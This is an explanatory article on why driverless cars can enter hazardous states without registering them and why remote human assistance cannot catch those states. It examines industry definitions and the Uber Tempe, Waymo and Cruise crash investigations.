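# Undetected hazardous states in autonomous vehicles and the limits of remote human assistance

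## What is a driverless car supposed to do when it cannot cope?

An undetected hazardous state is a situation in which an automated vehicle could cause or suffer harm but its driving software detects nothing wrong. The software therefore neither slows the car nor requests help. Waymo and Zoox, two American robotaxi companies, have both chosen what the industry calls remote assistance, in which people in a distant office advise a car that is stuck (Hans and Walter, 2025, *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*). Because these people normally act on a request from the car, they would not normally be alerted to a hazard that the software has missed.

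### The driving system and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis.

An ADS consists of a sequence of modules, which Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) group under "sense", "plan" and "act" in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. Perception software uses data from cameras and lidar (laser ranging) to locate the car and to detect and identify the objects around it. Prediction software estimates where those objects will be next. Planning software chooses a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed along that path. Control software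 turns the result into steering, throttle and braking. The planning software works only from the model of the street that perception and prediction produce, so if a pedestrian is missing from that model, it plans as if the pedestrian were not there.

J3016 has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving wherever a human could drive). Driverless taxis are Level 4. The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions with "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". At Level 3, a human has to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. The "defined conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. A car that cannot drive in snow can still be Level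 4, as long as snow is outside its domain and the car can respond safely when snow starts to fall.

A driverless car that cannot cope is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) quotes the standard's description of this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 system has to reach it on its own after a system failure or when it leaves its design domain. An earlier wording, reproduced in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), applied the term to trips that "cannot or should not be completed". The "should not" is the more demanding part because something has to judge that the trip should end. Stopping also doesn't always reduce risk. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated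 Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that simply stopping could be dangerous in the left lane of a motorway or inside a tunnel.

SAE International presents J3016 as a taxonomy and explicitly not as a safety standard, so "Level 4" does not certify how well a car performs. The levels describe the role that the designers intend for the system, which may differ from what the system manages on a given day. A Level 4 car that drives into a flooded underpass without slowing is still Level 4 in SAE's sense, even though it has failed to do what Level 4 systems are meant to do.

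### What a distant human can do

Shi and colleagues, who come from German research institutes, universities and suppliers, report that researchers describe remote help inconsistently, using the same term for different tasks and different terms for the same task. Three of these terms matter most.

The 2021 edition of J3016 defines *remote assistance* as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a distant human to a driverless vehicle, so that the trip can continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". The ADS does the driving throughout.

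In *remote driving*, a distant human performs part or all of the driving task, or of the fallback after a failure, in real time. This includes steering, braking and accelerating.

In *remote supervision*, a distant human continuously watches one or more vehicles and may step in unasked. Shi and colleagues treat "remote monitoring" as part of the other two activities rather than as a separate category, arguing that a person can watch effectively only if it is clear what to detect or react to.

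Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing assistance from driving by the stage at which the car's software processes the human's input. The human is assisting if the input enters at the sense or plan stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The distinction does not depend on the remote worker's equipment. Suppose a car has stopped for a dark patch that may be an obstacle or only a shadow. A remote worker could use a steering wheel and pedals to "drive" over the patch on the screen. This would still be assistance if the car's software took the input as information that the patch is harmless, then drove over it under its own control.

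Under Shi and colleagues' test, a remote human who classifies an object for the ADS is plainly providing assistance. But Bogdoll and colleagues argue that classification is part of the driving task, which the ADS must perform itself, so strictly speaking a remote assistant cannot supply it.

For undetected hazards, the more important question is who starts the exchange. Shi and colleagues distinguish reactive assistance, in which the car requests help, from proactive assistance, in which the human sees a need that the car has not reported and might, for instance, deactivate a vehicle with a defect. Proactive assistance requires someone to be watching, but their framework makes remote monitoring of an assisted car optional as long as the car stays inside its design domain. Similarly, German law has required a "technical supervisor" for Level 4 vehicles since 2021, but this person need not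 watch the vehicle continuously. The vocabulary of BSI (2023), the British standards body, narrows the role further by excluding the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

### The chain, on one blocked street

On a narrow street with a solid centre line, a driverless car might come up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane, with its hazard lights flashing and its driver indoors. The German Road Traffic Act, as Shi and colleagues summarise it, sets out fairly fully what should happen next.

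Perception software detects the van, and prediction software predicts that it will stay where it is. Planning software finds only one way forward, across the solid line, which traffic rules forbid. Under the Act, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition whenever it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. So the car slows and stops behind the van. It then has to notify the technical supervisor and send the information the supervisor needs to make a decision. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, describes much the same sequence and calls the circumstances that set off a request "triggers" (AVSC, 2023).

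The human looks at the pictures, sees an empty van and a clear oncoming lane, and either approves a manoeuvre the car has proposed or suggests another. The car has to check the manoeuvre, and it can refuse or stop again if the manoeuvre would put someone at risk. If the manoeuvre passes the check, the car steers round the van and carries on.

Hans and Walter hold that a remote assistant can help only when the car is stationary, whereas a remote driver can also take over while it is moving. Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving, so he has an interest in the comparison. Shi and colleagues add that an assistant's answer can weaken the car's own protection, because the software may disregard an object it had correctly detected if the assistant declares the area drivable. They therefore treat continuous monitoring as mandatory when such advice takes the car outside its design domain.

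Suppose the obstacle is a cable instead of the van. It hangs slack across the street at windscreen height, and the perception software does not detect it. The model shows an open road, so the planner does not brake, no trigger fires, and nothing appears on the remote worker's screen. The later steps in the chain never start, even if all of them are in working order.

A simple calculation shows how strong this dependence is. Suppose an ADS detects a share $d$ of the hazardous states it enters, and the rest of the chain (the braking, the request for help, the human's answer and the car's next move) resolves a share $r$ of those it detects. A share $1 - dr$ then remains unresolved. With invented figures of $d = 0.95$ and $r = 0.90$, that is 14.5%. Raising $r$ to 1 would reduce it to 5%, and any further reduction would require a higher $d$. The guidance on training remote assistants that AVSC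 (2026) published in August can raise $r$, but raising $d$ is a separate task. A mandatory Chinese standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems at least touches on that task. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the standard takes effect in July 2027 and sets requirements for both triggering and executing minimum-risk strategies.

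The industry's arrangement, in which the car alone is responsible for safety and the remote human only gets it moving again, is still coherent. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long criticised the industry's safety practice, accepts that division in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He says frequent calls for help may be an economic worry but are not a sign of danger. He is concerned about a car that does not call when it should and "is driving confused without realizing it". Bogdoll and colleagues, who are more optimistic, write that an automated system can "often" detect the rare situations it cannot handle, after which remote humans can resolve them, but this leaves the undetected situations that concern Koopman.

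### Hazardous states, registered and unregistered

*From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2018) divides the possible states of a vehicle in traffic into a safe region, a hazardous region and a mishap region. In the hazardous region, harm has not yet happened but can, and a good response leads back towards safety. Törngren and colleagues stress that such a state includes both the vehicle and its surroundings. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h is safe on an empty road but in a hazardous state if a child is about to run out from behind a parked van.

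A hazardous state, then, is a combination of vehicle state and surroundings that can lead to harm unless something changes. Whether one exists is a fact about the street. Whether the ADS registers one is a fact about the software. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | ADS registers a hazard | ADS registers no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous state present** | Handled hazard | Undetected hazardous state |
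| **No hazardous state** | False alarm | Normal driving |

The term "handled hazard" is slightly misleading, because a system can detect a hazard and still respond badly to it. It may brake too late or pull over in the wrong place, or its human adviser may give the wrong answer. These failures need different remedies from failures to detect a hazard.

An ADS can detect an object without registering the hazard. If it tracks the child accurately but predicts that the child will stay on the pavement, the hazardous state is undetected for as long as that prediction stands. This is often brief, because the child's first step changes the prediction and moves the state one cell to the left in the table. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres in each second before that happens.

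From the inside, an undetected hazardous state looks exactly like normal driving. A formula from Törngren and colleagues makes the reason plain. They count a driving scenario as acceptable when

$$\hat{R}(m, \Delta t) < R_{\max}$$

where $m$ is the monitored environment, $\hat{R}$ is the risk that the system estimates for the next $\Delta t$ seconds, and $R_{\max}$ is a threshold. The estimate depends on $m$, which contains what perception has reported. Leave the cable out of $m$ and the estimated risk stays low, however near the cable is. Lowering the threshold makes the system more cautious about the things it has perceived, at the price of more false alarms, but it does little for a thing that is absent from $m$ altogether.

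### When detection is impossible

Törngren and colleagues at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm also set out the intended course of events as a state machine, a diagram of the conditions a vehicle can be in and the transitions between them. The upper part covers driving without critical errors in the car's automation. If another vehicle swerves, for example, the car passes from nominal operation into a hazardous event. If the automation detects the event, it can start a safety manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. If it does not detect the event in time, a crash may follow.

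The lower part of the diagram covers critical errors inside the automation. Törngren and colleagues consider it essential that the car detects such errors with high probability. Where detection is not possible, they write, the vehicle enters undetected hazardous events "with unknown consequences". These events can end in a crash, in later detection, or in a recovery, where the error passes and the car returns to fault-free driving. The diagram omits these transitions for simplicity. Since only the first outcome involves a collision, a car can pass through an undetected hazardous state intact and without anyone noticing, because the cable happened to hang just high enough to miss it or because another driver braked.

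Törngren and colleagues propose a second, simpler software channel, which they call a "safety supervisor". It has its own sensors, checks the main channel and takes over if that channel fails, with no human involved. Their work is a position paper without experiments. In their proposal, both channels are responsible for detecting faults in the main channel's hardware or design, each by its own means. For performance limitations, such as an object that perception misses, they say the responsibility of both channels needs further investigation, and they think it reasonable to assume that the second channel cannot overcome all such limitations. For common-cause failures, where one fault disables both channels at once, they make neither channel responsible for detection on the road and rely on good practice at the design stage.

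## How can a car be in danger and not register it?

A car fails to register a hazard when its planner's model of the street differs from the actual street in a way that matters. Törngren and colleagues trace hazardous events to four sources: random hardware faults, systematic faults such as design errors, situations that arise outside the driving system, and performance limitations, such as a limited ability to detect objects in certain conditions. Performance limitations are especially hard to detect because they appear only in particular situations and involve no broken parts that a check could find.

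### Seven mechanisms

In the simplest case, the car misses an object, and its model of the road shows an empty lane where there is a chain or a person. The object may be too thin for the sensors to pick out, hidden behind something, or outside their field of view. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, Uber's test cars in Arizona in 2018 carried radars that alternated between a long-range scan, reaching 180 metres across a 20-degree field, and a medium-range scan, reaching 65 metres across 90 degrees. A distant object could therefore fall between the long-range beams, leaving only the lidar and cameras to detect it.

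Perception software can also detect an object but misclassify it, for example by labeling a walking person as a stationary unknown object. Prediction software relies on the class because a vehicle in a lane will generally follow the lane, while a pedestrian may not. A learned classifier can be highly confident even when it is wrong. Software can also misclassify events. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 classified the impact as a side collision.

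In other cases the car detects the object but mispredicts its motion. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a recall notice filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes an example. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare, which may well be right, since one truck accounts for both collisions. But both cars ran the same software, so the second was clearly not an independent check on the first.

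Sensors can disagree, so the software needs a rule for choosing between them. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the Tempe investigation, explains that Uber's system gave certain tracking methods priority over others and also considered how recent each observation was. When the favoured sensor is wrong, a ranking like this leads the software to set aside correct evidence, and its model of the surroundings may show no sign of the conflict.

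A car can also leave its operational design domain without detecting it. For example, the rain can become too heavy for the system while the car's model still represents an ordinary trip in permitted conditions. Uber's software enforced only part of its domain. It would engage only on routes that Uber had mapped beforehand, but the human operator had to enforce the limits on heavy rain and snow. A driverless car has no operator in the seat, so the software itself has to detect that the rain is too heavy.

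Maps go out of date, so a car's map may show a ramp as open after a road crew has closed it. The car then depends on reading the signs. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise and into freeway construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The car's information about the traffic around it can become outdated within seconds if something passes out of view and the software keeps estimating its position from its last known movement.

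The seventh mechanism is a component that fails silently. Uber's car sounded an alert and handed back control when it detected a sensor error or a system fault, but a silent failure triggers no alert. A camera might repeat its last frame, or a knock might push a lidar slightly out of line between calibrations, which Uber carried out about every six months. The car's model of its surroundings would then look complete but be wrong. The design by Törngren and colleagues includes a "live signal" between the car's two software channels, and losing that signal shows that the sender has stopped working. The signal is less useful when a component keeps running but sends bad data, so they also suggest plausibility checks, such as comparing the path the car planned with the path it actually drove.

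### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

Several of these mechanisms combined in the best-documented case. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running the developmental ADS of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

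Detection did not help because of how the software predicted paths. It combined a goal, based on the object's class, with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. It gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the software dropped the tracking history and started again.

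The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from Uber's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) for most of it.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
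| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds, the software treated her as a new object with no history and no measurable velocity, so the earlier estimate was of no use. Each later change of classification erased her history again. A few successive positions would have shown her moving steadily sideways across the road, but the software seldom kept enough of them, and when it did, it assumed that anything classified as a vehicle or bicycle was travelling along the lane.

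The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking. Even so, the software could have predicted a crossing from her measured velocity if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

The car was in an undetected hazardous state for about four seconds while continuously tracking the person it was about to hit. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³.

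From this point on, the failure was in how the system responded. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking ("action suppression") while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the safety driver took over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

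A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests how much each part of the design mattered. If braking builds up at a rate $j$ to a maximum $a$, the build-up takes $t_r = a/j$, and a car travelling at speed $v$ stops in

$$s = v t_r - \frac{j t_r^3}{6} + \frac{(v - a t_r/2)^2}{2a}$$

With $v = 20$ m/s and Uber's limits of $a = 7$ m/s² and $j = 5$ m/s³, the stopping distance is 42 metres. At 2.6 seconds before impact the car was still nearly 50 metres away, so with a correct prediction at that moment it could have stopped without exceeding its limits. At 1.2 seconds it had a little over 20 metres left. Braking at once, without the suppression, would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking built up so slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. So the one-second delay,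 which draws most of the criticism, probably did less harm than the four seconds of wrong predictions before it.

The estimate leaves out the extra time a slower car gives a pedestrian to walk clear. That effect dominates in Volvo's simulation of its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever the ADS was driving. The Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors, so the result is a best case. Volvo and Uber had considered the braking system and the ADS incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

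The safety driver was the only safeguard that did not depend on the software detecting a hazard. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from about 6 seconds before the impact until 1 second before. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber later removed the suppression period and kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed. It then ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the actual impact. The NTSB notes that this was Uber's own simulation and that the software included other changes. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

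### A bus, a utility pole and wet concrete

The later cases involved cars with nobody at the wheel. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes the software's error. The car had perceived both halves of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear half then completely hid the front half, and the bus slowed. The software modelled the hidden front half as still moving forward and predicted that the rear half would follow it. The whole bus was actually braking directly ahead, and the car began to slow too late.

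The car's sensors had a clear view of the rear of the bus, but its software gave more weight to an outdated estimate of a part that was out of sight. This behaviour came from a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise updated its whole fleet within two days of the crash.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. Gizmodo reports that the car was travelling at 8 mph. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once. The pole had to stand within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had to give the pole a "low damage score". The pole had to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo changed both the software and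 the map.

*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash*, a 2024 post on the Safe Autonomy blog, suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the error. It also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's recall report does not address that question.

Far less is public about the driverless Cruise car that got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco in August 2023. Mihalascu (2023), in *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*, reports that the car entered a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue and its front wheels sank into a freshly poured surface. Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023) adds that there were cones around the site and workers with flags at each end of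 the block. In a statement quoted by AutoUA, Cruise confirmed that the car "drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete" but did not give a cause.

The software presumably mistook the concrete for ordinary road. Wet concrete is flat and lies where the road should be, and being wet makes it dangerous but barely changes its shape. But the cones and flag workers indicated that the street was closed, and the car either failed to recognise them or failed to draw that conclusion. Cruise's statement is consistent with either.

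### Known and unknown scenarios

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The Tempe, bus and pole cases all fall mainly under ISO 21448.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers address known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the operational design domain. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road testing so that they can address those too. They do not have to find every one, but they must argue that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low.

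A hazard is "unknown" here if the developers did not foresee it, and "undetected" if the car does not register it in traffic. A hazard is often one but not the other. The NTSB faulted Uber for inadequately managing the "anticipated" risk of its system's limitations, which included the failure to predict a pedestrian crossing mid-block. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the scenario was hardly unknown, but the car did not register it. A car may also brake correctly for something none of its developers imagined.

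Developers can't list every hazardous scenario before the cars go out, partly because a hazard can depend on a combination of conditions. Waymo's pole collision needed four conditions together, and there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four conditions from a list of 100. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can tell which by reading the list. The list must also contain the right conditions. Before March 2023, a developer might not have thought to include the front half of a bus being hidden by its own rear half.

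Test driving is a slow way to find such combinations. Uber's test fleet had completed the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If a particular failure does not occur in 50,000 independent trips, its rate can be said with 95% confidence only to be below about 3 in 50,000, or one in 17,000 trips. Even this holds only if the software and the traffic stay the same throughout. In practice the software changes every few weeks or months, and one such change caused the Cruise bus error.

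Machine learning adds another difficulty. Törngren and colleagues point out that a learned system acquires its behaviour from examples, so there is no formal specification to test it against. Reviewers also find it harder to spot errors by inspecting the code than they would with conventional software.

The planner proposed by Gleirscher and Kugele shows in a few symbols what an incomplete list does to a car on the road. Engineers first draw up a set of hazards $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Each hazard $h_i$ has a phase $p_{h_i}$, which is 0 when the hazard is inactive and takes other values when it is active, mitigated or has contributed to a mishap. The planner's state is then

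$$\sigma = (p_{h_1}, \dots, p_{h_n})$$

and the state $(0, \dots, 0)$ counts as safe by definition. A hazard that the engineers left out has no position in this expression. If it arises while all the listed hazards are inactive, $\sigma$ remains $(0, \dots, 0)$ and the planner treats the car as safe. Gleirscher and Kugele are open about this condition, since their stated safety goal extends only to the hazards "identified".

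Törngren and colleagues accept that nobody can define every hazardous event beforehand, and they rely on the car's running risk estimate to catch unlisted combinations of the objects that perception has reported. They also note that tightly controlling the design domain, for instance by giving automated vehicles their own lane, makes many hazardous events unlikely or eliminates them. This is probably the most dependable way to reduce unknown hazards, but it is also the most expensive for a taxi company, whose customers want to go everywhere.

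### Noticed, but given too little weight

In the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, Uber's car registered the hazard but responded too weakly. Carscoops reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater but kept driving at reduced speed until the water swept it away.

The utility pole is a borderline case. Waymo's perception system evidently detected the pole, because it gave the pole a damage score. The recall report does not define "damage score", but the name suggests an estimate of the harm from hitting the object. If the low score meant that contact would be harmless, the car had not registered a hazard at all. If it meant that contact would do some harm, but too little to justify changing the plan, the car had registered the hazard but underrated it, though someone in the alley would have seen no difference.

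NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains and gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told it of nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded". This covers failures of both detection and response, and the report does not give the number of collisions for each.

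A car may roll into a chain across a car park entrance without slowing for several reasons. The software may have missed the chain, mistaken it for something harmless such as a strip of plastic tape, or recognised it but given too little weight to avoiding it. In each case the car approaches at the same speed and sends no request for help, so its behaviour does not show which error occurred. Late braking would not show the cause either, since it could come from late detection or from a slow response to early detection.

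If the car fails to detect a chain, the repair may require other sensors or more training examples. If it detects the chain but underrates the danger, the planner may need only a different weighting. Waymo says its safety processes had identified such barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA's inquiry, and that the software it released in November 2024 made these collisions much less likely. Outsiders can do little to check which repair it made. In the recall reports on the towed pickup, the bus, the pole and the chains, the "Description of the Cause" field contains only "NR", for "not reported". The NTSB could distinguish the two kinds of failure in Tempe because Uber gave it a playback of the sensor data and a record of how the software had classified the woman at each moment.

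## What went wrong in the Cruise crash of October 2023?

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. As in Tempe, enough data is public to separate detection failures from response failures.

The main source is Cruise (2024), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise had told regulators, and a technical appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both, and Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the appendix is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the two reports' timelines and judges Cruise more harshly on the same data.

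### The crash, second by second

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane. A Nissan was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. On the far side, the woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

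| Seconds | Event | Speed of Cruise car | What its software registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman enters the crosswalk and starts across the car's lane | 5.5 mph | A pedestrian who will clear the lane in time |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane | 13.5 mph | A pedestrian outside its path |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph | Nothing that threatens its own path |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph | Nothing that threatens its own path |
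| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph | A pedestrian, on and off |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph | A side collision |
| 1.78 | First stop | 0 | An unacceptable stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Up to 7.7 mph | No person in the way |
| 5.8 | The car begins its final stop | Slowing | A malfunction |
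| 8.8 | Final stop, 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 | No person underneath |

The car's lidar had detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact, and the software correctly classed her as a pedestrian throughout the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the car's lane. In that time the car more than doubled its speed, because a learned prediction model calculated, correctly, that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. But as Koopman notes, California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Following that rule would have left the car more room to respond to what happened next.

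She then stopped for oncoming traffic, in front of the Nissan. The Cruise car's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would cross its own, but not whether the two might hit each other. One of the Cruise car's cameras recorded the impact, yet the car held its speed for another second. A safe rule would have required braking for a collision a few feet away, since nobody can predict where the people in it will end up. In the terms used here, the car was in an undetected hazardous state for about 2.5 seconds, until its collision checker predicted an impact 0.41 seconds ahead.

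The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, while the Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent. Koopman compares this to forgetting that she was there. A person who drops out of tracking next to the car is still nearby, so a safe rule would have kept her in the model and slowed the car until the sensors detected her again.

The car sent its first brake command about half a second after the pedestrian landed. It was braking for an unidentified object, which the software treated as a possible person. Koopman counts this among the things that went right.

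Exponent calculated that the car had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid touching her. She landed at that instant, so the car had no time left to react. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, and a car that braked in response to that impact should have stopped before reaching her. Exponent wrote in its summary that contact "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had done so, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. It makes a stronger case that a human driver could not have avoided her. It allows drivers 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, which is more than the 2.9 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the car's. Some drivers would still have braked and hit her at a lower speed.

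### The wrong diagnosis

The collision detection system registered the impact correctly. It then checked where tracked objects had been just before the impact to work out which part of the car had been struck. The car's body hid most of the woman from the relevant lidars, so only a raised leg, pointing towards the next lane, was visible. The system placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

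This mattered because Cruise's software chose its response by the likely severity of injury. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The software ranked the supposed side collision as less severe and chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic. After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a person, so its patchy classification of the woman made no difference and the car moved off even though the software had registered a collision with a person.

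A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have met the manoeuvre's requirements, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot. If either error had been absent, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Instead, it stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again.

For the next seven seconds, a camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds, a mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, and it slowed to a halt. Luu, in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, explains that the software had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. This second misdiagnosis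 ended the dragging. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet before finding a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to this crash, so, like the Tempe crash, it falls mainly under ISO 21448.

A pull-over is supposed to reduce the risk that other traffic hits a stopped car. It is worth making only if

$$pD < W$$

where $p$ is the probability that someone is under or against the car, $D$ is the harm from moving in that case, and $W$ is the expected harm from standing in the lane until somebody has checked. After hitting what it treated as a person, and with no idea where that person was, the car had no grounds for a $p$ near zero. $D$ was a grave injury. $W$ was probably small on a street with a 25 mph limit, and moving could hardly reduce it, since the car was already in the lane it was trying to reach. But the software's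 model had nobody in the way, so in effect it set $p$ to zero.

Koopman would forbid any movement until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone under the car. He speculates that public anger over stranded robotaxis blocking streets encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

### What the remote staff could have done

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona, and none of them was watching the car continuously. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second clip. According to Koopman, they had live video and sound within 5 seconds, while the car was still dragging the woman. Notes from Cruise's internal review record that one operator saw her "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and that another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts because one operator declined an interview and the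 other did not respond. According to a message from Cruise's chief operating officer, which Luu transcribes, the car moved one or two lengths "before RA connection" (RA is remote assistance). The accounts differ on how far the car had gone when the assistants connected, but in all of them it had already started moving.

The clip notified the staff of a collision, and nothing in the software made the next movement wait for their answer. To change the outcome, a remote human would have had to fit the whole exchange into the car's own timetable:

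| What the human would have had to notice | What a command could still prevent | Seconds for it to reach the car |
|---|---|---|
| The woman stops in the next lane | Contact with the Cruise car | 3.9 |
| The Nissan hits her | Contact with the Cruise car | 2.1 |
| She lands in front of the car | Contact with the Cruise car | 0 |
| The Cruise car hits her | The dragging | 1.8 |

Exponent estimates that a driver in the seat would take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to an expected hazard and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. A remote human would need extra time for the video to arrive and the command to travel back. Someone already watching this one car might have braked in time if they had treated the woman's stop in the next lane as a danger. Someone who connected after 5 seconds could not have prevented the dragging, because even with a two-second response, the command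 would have arrived at about 7 seconds, when the car was already slowing.

If the car had waited, the remote staff could have taken a minute to check the cameras. They would have had enough reason to keep the car still if they had seen the pedestrian's legs on the left-hand camera, or if they had seen her fall in front of the bumper and then couldn't find her on any camera.

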